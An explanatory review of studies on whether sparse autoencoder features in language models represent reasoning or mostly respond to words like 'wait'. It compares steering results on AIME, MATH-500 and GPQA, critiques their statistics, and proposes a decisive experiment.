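Several research groups have reported SAE features that control how a language model reasons. Another group argues that these features mostly respond to the wording of reasoning texts. One study from each side amplified features at twice their maximum activation and measured benchmark scores. The scores mostly rose in one study and mostly fell in the other.

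The dispute is about features that are active in a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. Chains of thought often contain words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". A feature could be active there because the model uses it to check a step, or only because the feature detects or promotes one of these words.

### Features chosen by their activity around ten words

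Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that the company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They picked ten words that are much more common in such reasoning than in ordinary worked solutions. They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 19 and scored each feature $i$:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = s_i H_i^{0.7} - s'_i.$$

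Here $s_i$ is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, and $s'_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest if the feature responds equally to all ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" scores poorly.

Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 top-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tried steering ten features at strengths from 1 to 8 times the maximum activation and chose 2. At that strength, only 9 of the 46 raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by half a point or more. They ran the main test on these nine and on feature 3942, which shortened the model's answers. Their table covers seven of these last ten features.

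The other two benchmarks were AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Scores are percentages, based on a majority vote over four answers.

| Feature amplified | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 93.2 | 50.0 | 12,400 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 46.5 | 11,100 |
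| 4395 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 52.0 | 14,700 |
| 16441 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 14,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 14,100 |
| 25953 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 53.0 | 12,800 |
| 46691 | 56.7 | 94.2 | 54.0 | 14,000 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 95.0 | 53.0 | 12,000 |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, amounts to four more problems solved. Even if steering corrected four answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The MATH-500 gains are partly due to selection, because Galichin and colleagues had picked the features by their MATH-500 scores.

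GPQA is a fairer test, since it wasn't used in the selection. Six features raised the score by 1 to 4 points, or two to eight questions. However, all six gains are measured against the same unsteered score, so any error in that score would affect all of them. The table also has no random directions or unrelated features for comparison.

Five of the six features made the reasoning longer. The exception, feature 61104, had the largest gain on AIME but shortened the answers on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain its gain, if the gain is real.

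Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in SAEs trained on the ordinary Llama model. They found none when the training data was only general text, and 4 per cent when it also included reasoning traces. When they used both the reasoning model and the traces, they found 51 or 60 per cent, depending on the order of training. This is some evidence against the simplest objection, because a feature that only detects "wait" should also appear in the ordinary model when it processes the same traces. But a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have missed a feature whose direction had rotated.

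### Two other reports of better scores

In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write a verbal and a symbolic version of the reasoning for 100 mathematics problems. They then looked for features whose average activation differed most between the two versions, rather than using a word list. Steering raised accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was from 78.6 to 83.4 per cent, on the dataset that had supplied the 100 problems.

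Li and colleagues searched for good features and steering strengths on a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, then reported GSM8K results on the same sample, so those gains are probably larger than they would be on new questions. They also derived a direction from the same pairs of texts without using an SAE. On the DeepSeek Llama model, steering with this direction did slightly better on average than steering with the SAE features, so the gains are weak evidence that the SAE isolated anything special.

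He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, reported much larger effects. They looked for features that were more active with prompts for step-by-step reasoning than with prompts for a direct answer, then steered one feature at the first generated token only. With a direct-answer prompt, this raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GSM8K from 18.2 to 70.9 per cent and its average answer length from 5 to 101 tokens.

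Steering clearly made the model write out its working. When the prompt had already asked for that, steering barely changed accuracy, which was 92.7 per cent without it and 92.8 with it. This fits He and colleagues' view that the feature triggers reasoning but does not improve it. A single opening word might also be enough to produce the effect, as "Since" was for Xie's mathematics feature. An experimenter could check this by giving the unsteered model the steered model's first word.

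He and colleagues tested whether their feature only tracks the style of step-by-step answers. They asked a Llama model to restate problems using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations. The feature was less active than with a direct prompt, so those words alone do not activate it. They also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3-4B while the model reasoned step by step. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent, although the answers stayed long. This suggests that the features matter, but the table has no comparison with suppressing 25 other features, which might also ruin the arithmetic.

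On GPQA, steering made little difference or lowered the score. He and colleagues attribute this to the questions not needing much step-by-step reasoning, but the real reason may be a length limit. With step-by-step prompts, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, and its accuracy was 18.8 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model probably reached the limit before it could answer.

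### Injected words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the usual ways of finding such features. They collected 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation on each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

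$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{reasoning} - \bar{a}_{other}}{s_{pooled}}.$$

The top 100 features were the candidates. For each one, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active, inserted a few of them into general text and measured how much its activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and used the largest effect. If a feature represents reasoning, adding three stray words to a text should hardly change its activation.

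In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates responded to the injected tokens. Across all 22 combinations, which included other models and ranking methods, the range was 43 to 96 per cent. Noise can't explain these figures, because with 500 passages per condition, the largest of eight null effects would rarely reach the 0.2 threshold.

However, the threshold of 0.2 standard deviations is low, and many features passed it without a large rise in activation. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, with mathematical reasoning as the contrast, 45 of 100 candidates passed, but only 23 showed a large effect (0.8 or more). Across all candidates there, injecting the words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The words therefore account for much of the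 activation of some features, but not for all of the difference between the two kinds of text.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to favour such words. Suppose every reasoning activation has a component of length 1 along one fixed direction, representing a word such as "wait", and a varying component of about the same length spread over 100 other directions. Each of those 100 coordinates is then typically about 0.1. A sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.2. The word's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8, keeping 64 per cent of its squared length. Most of the small coordinates become zero, and together they keep only about 1 per cent of their combined squared length.

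The result depends on the assumption that the word has a fixed direction and reasoning does not. If some part of reasoning also had a fixed direction, the SAE would keep it just as easily. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as a simplified motivation for their experiments, not a full account of how SAEs learn.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

For each combination, Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 candidates that had not responded to injected words, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, analyzed texts that activated each feature and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature to more than half of its maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should leave its activation below 5 per cent of the maximum.

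Gemini wrote five of each kind per round and stopped once three of each had worked, usually within two rounds. It then judged whether the feature represented reasoning, and it rejected all 248 features. One feature, for example, was active on "First, I need to" at the start of some arithmetic about marbles. It was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", and inactive when the arithmetic began "Start by noting the 7 marbles".

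This is strong evidence against labeling that feature "reasoning", since only the phrasing changed between the two versions and the arithmetic stayed the same. The result of zero out of 248 is harder to interpret because the test had no positive control. Nobody knows whether a feature with a well-established label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would pass a similar test that looks for three exceptions of each kind.

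The short passages may also have favoured features of this type. If most of the passages came from the beginning of a chain of thought, where models announce their plans, the contrast would pick out phrases such as "First, I need to" more often than the checking and backtracking that come later. Many of the rejected features responded to such planning phrases.

These tests also measure only when a feature is active, not what it does. A feature that detects "First, I need to" might still help the model make a plan. The suppression result from He and colleagues suggests that some features with similar origins have large effects on arithmetic.

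### The steering test on Gemma-3-12B

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test, which they treat as supplementary. They took the three features with the highest Cohen's $d$ at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, using the mathematical reasoning data, and added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. The prompts included one worked example, and the model could write up to 16,384 tokens. The percentages they report fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 30 and 198:

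| Feature amplified | AIME | GPQA | Change on GPQA, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (26.7%) | 75 (37.9%) | – |
| 1053 | 6 (20.0%) | 27 (13.6%) | −24.2 (−32.5 to −16.0) |
| 0 | 3 (10.0%) | 40 (20.2%) | −17.7 (−26.4 to −8.9) |
| 578 | 8 (26.7%) | 66 (33.3%) | −4.5 (−14.0 to 4.9) |

The intervals treat the steered and unsteered runs as independent, because the table doesn't show which questions changed.

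The AIME results are too noisy to support any conclusion. A score of 8 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14 to 44 per cent. The model solved five fewer problems with feature 0 amplified, but even if it lost five and gained none, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6 per cent of the time.

On GPQA, steering with features 1053 and 0 lowered the model's score by too much to attribute to chance, even assuming that it got none of the same questions right in both runs. Ma and colleagues' abstract describes the changes as minimal, but a fall from 75 correct answers to 27 is not minimal. The loss from feature 578 could easily be due to chance.

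Averaging over the three features hides these differences. The mean score is 18.9 per cent on AIME and 22.4 per cent on GPQA, falls of 7.8 and 15.5 points. On GPQA, two features lowered the score by more than the average, and the third may not have lowered it at all. Because there are only three features and their effects vary so widely, the 95 per cent interval for the average effect on GPQA of features chosen this way runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 9.

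Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For feature 0 this could be bad luck, since a model that guessed every answer would score 20.2 per cent or less about 7 per cent of the time. For feature 1053, the chance of guessing producing a score that low is less than one in a thousand. Even a model that had lost its knowledge of science should get about a quarter of the questions right. With feature 1053 amplified, the model therefore probably gave many unreadable answers, because it repeated itself, ran out of tokens or left out the answer letter. If its readable answers were as accurate as usual, only about 36 per cent of its answers were readable. This is an inference, because the table doesn't give the share of readable answers.

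If it is correct, the GPQA losses are mainly evidence that the steering was too strong for this model. Galichin and colleagues chose twice the maximum after trying several strengths on the DeepSeek Llama model, but the same multiple can disturb a different model much more. Ma and colleagues report only this strength, without a dose-response curve or matched random directions.

The test also differs from Galichin and colleagues' experiment in too many ways to count as a failed replication. The model was not trained specifically for long reasoning, the features were selected by a different rule, and nobody had screened them for an effect on accuracy. Ma and colleagues did run their injection and counterexample tests on the DeepSeek Llama model with Galichin and colleagues' SAE, but they tested candidates ranked by Cohen's $d$, not the 46 features in dispute.

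The result also doesn't conflict with the large gains that He and colleagues reported on the same Gemma model. They got those gains when they prompted the model to answer directly, whereas Ma and colleagues were already prompting it to reason step by step.

### Gains from inserting a word

Ma and colleagues argue that benchmark scores under steering do not reliably show whether a feature represents reasoning. Amplifying a feature that only detects the word "wait" may also make the model write it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier raised benchmark scores by adding "wait" when a model was about to stop reasoning. Steering could therefore raise scores even if the feature represented only that word.

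The argument applies to gains in benchmark scores, while a loss may only mean that steering damaged the output. In both cases the model may be reasoning, but the steered feature isn't necessarily part of that reasoning. The feature may only make the model produce the word that triggers the reasoning.

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered the DeepSeek Llama model and Qwen3-8B towards five strategies, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. As a control, they directly raised the scores of words typical of each strategy. Three language models judged whether the changed text showed the strategy more clearly than the original. On AIME problems, steering succeeded in 76 per cent of cases and boosting words in 41 per cent. In one example, boosting made the model write "another value" and carry on testing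 numbers as before, while steering made it try a new approach.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode more than keywords. Their choice of layer weakens this conclusion. In the main experiments they steered at the model's last layer, after which there are no more attention or MLP layers. Apart from the final normalisation, steering there raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others by fixed amounts. This is also a form of word boosting, applied to the whole vocabulary instead of a short list. It worked better than boosting the short list, but it could only work by changing which words the model wrote, which is close to what Ma and colleagues suspect.

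In another experiment, they added "wait" after wrong answers so that the model would continue reasoning, with or without steering. Averaged over six combinations of model and benchmark, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected was 7 percentage points higher with steering. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek Llama model corrected 21 per cent of its errors without steering and 33 per cent with it. So a single "wait" doesn't account for the whole gain, though a separate trained model also chose which strategy to steer towards for each problem. Ordinary steering vectors aimed at particular strategies raised the share by only about 2 points.

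Fang and colleagues also found that most features chosen with ReasonScore failed to control any strategy. The success rate was 33 per cent in the DeepSeek Llama model and 27 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 61 and 52 per cent for features chosen by the words they promote.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by their activations. They accept that some features may respond both to a word and to some aspect of reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. They do not claim that SAEs cannot capture anything relevant to reasoning.

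### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would use one model and one SAE for both groups' features. The obvious choice is the DeepSeek Llama model at layer 19, because both groups have already worked with it. The experimenter would steer all 46 of Galichin and colleagues' features, 46 of Ma and colleagues' candidates, unrelated features of similar strength, and matched random directions. Each would be steered at several levels, starting below its natural maximum.

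To separate a feature's effect from that of the words it promotes, an experimenter could steer the model while blocking the words the feature promotes most. In a second condition, the experimenter could insert those words into the unsteered model's output as often as they appear under steering without the block. If blocking the words removes the gain and inserting them restores it, Ma and colleagues' explanation is right for that feature. If the gain remains despite the block and inserting the words doesn't reproduce it, the feature does more than promote those words. Blocking words could itself harm the reasoning, so the baseline should be the unsteered model with the same words blocked.

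The benchmarks would have to be much larger. If steering changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the questions, detecting a real gain of 4 points with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,000 questions. For the same chance of detection, the gain would have to be about 9 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and about 23 points on the 30 problems of AIME. All the gains that Galichin and colleagues report on these two benchmarks are smaller than these thresholds. The questions should not have been used in the selection process, and the results should include the share of readable answers and the length of the reasoning.

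Finally, the experimenter would need to test what the features do at natural strength. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, took a step in this direction by copying features from step-by-step runs into direct runs of two small Pythia models. The experimenter could do the reverse on the DeepSeek model, giving a feature its value from a direct answer while the model reasons. If the feature takes part in reasoning, this change should lower accuracy on mathematics more than on equally long tasks that need little deduction, and more than the same change to unrelated features does. If changing single features has no such effect, the experimenter should repeat the test on groups of features, since other features may compensate when only one is changed.
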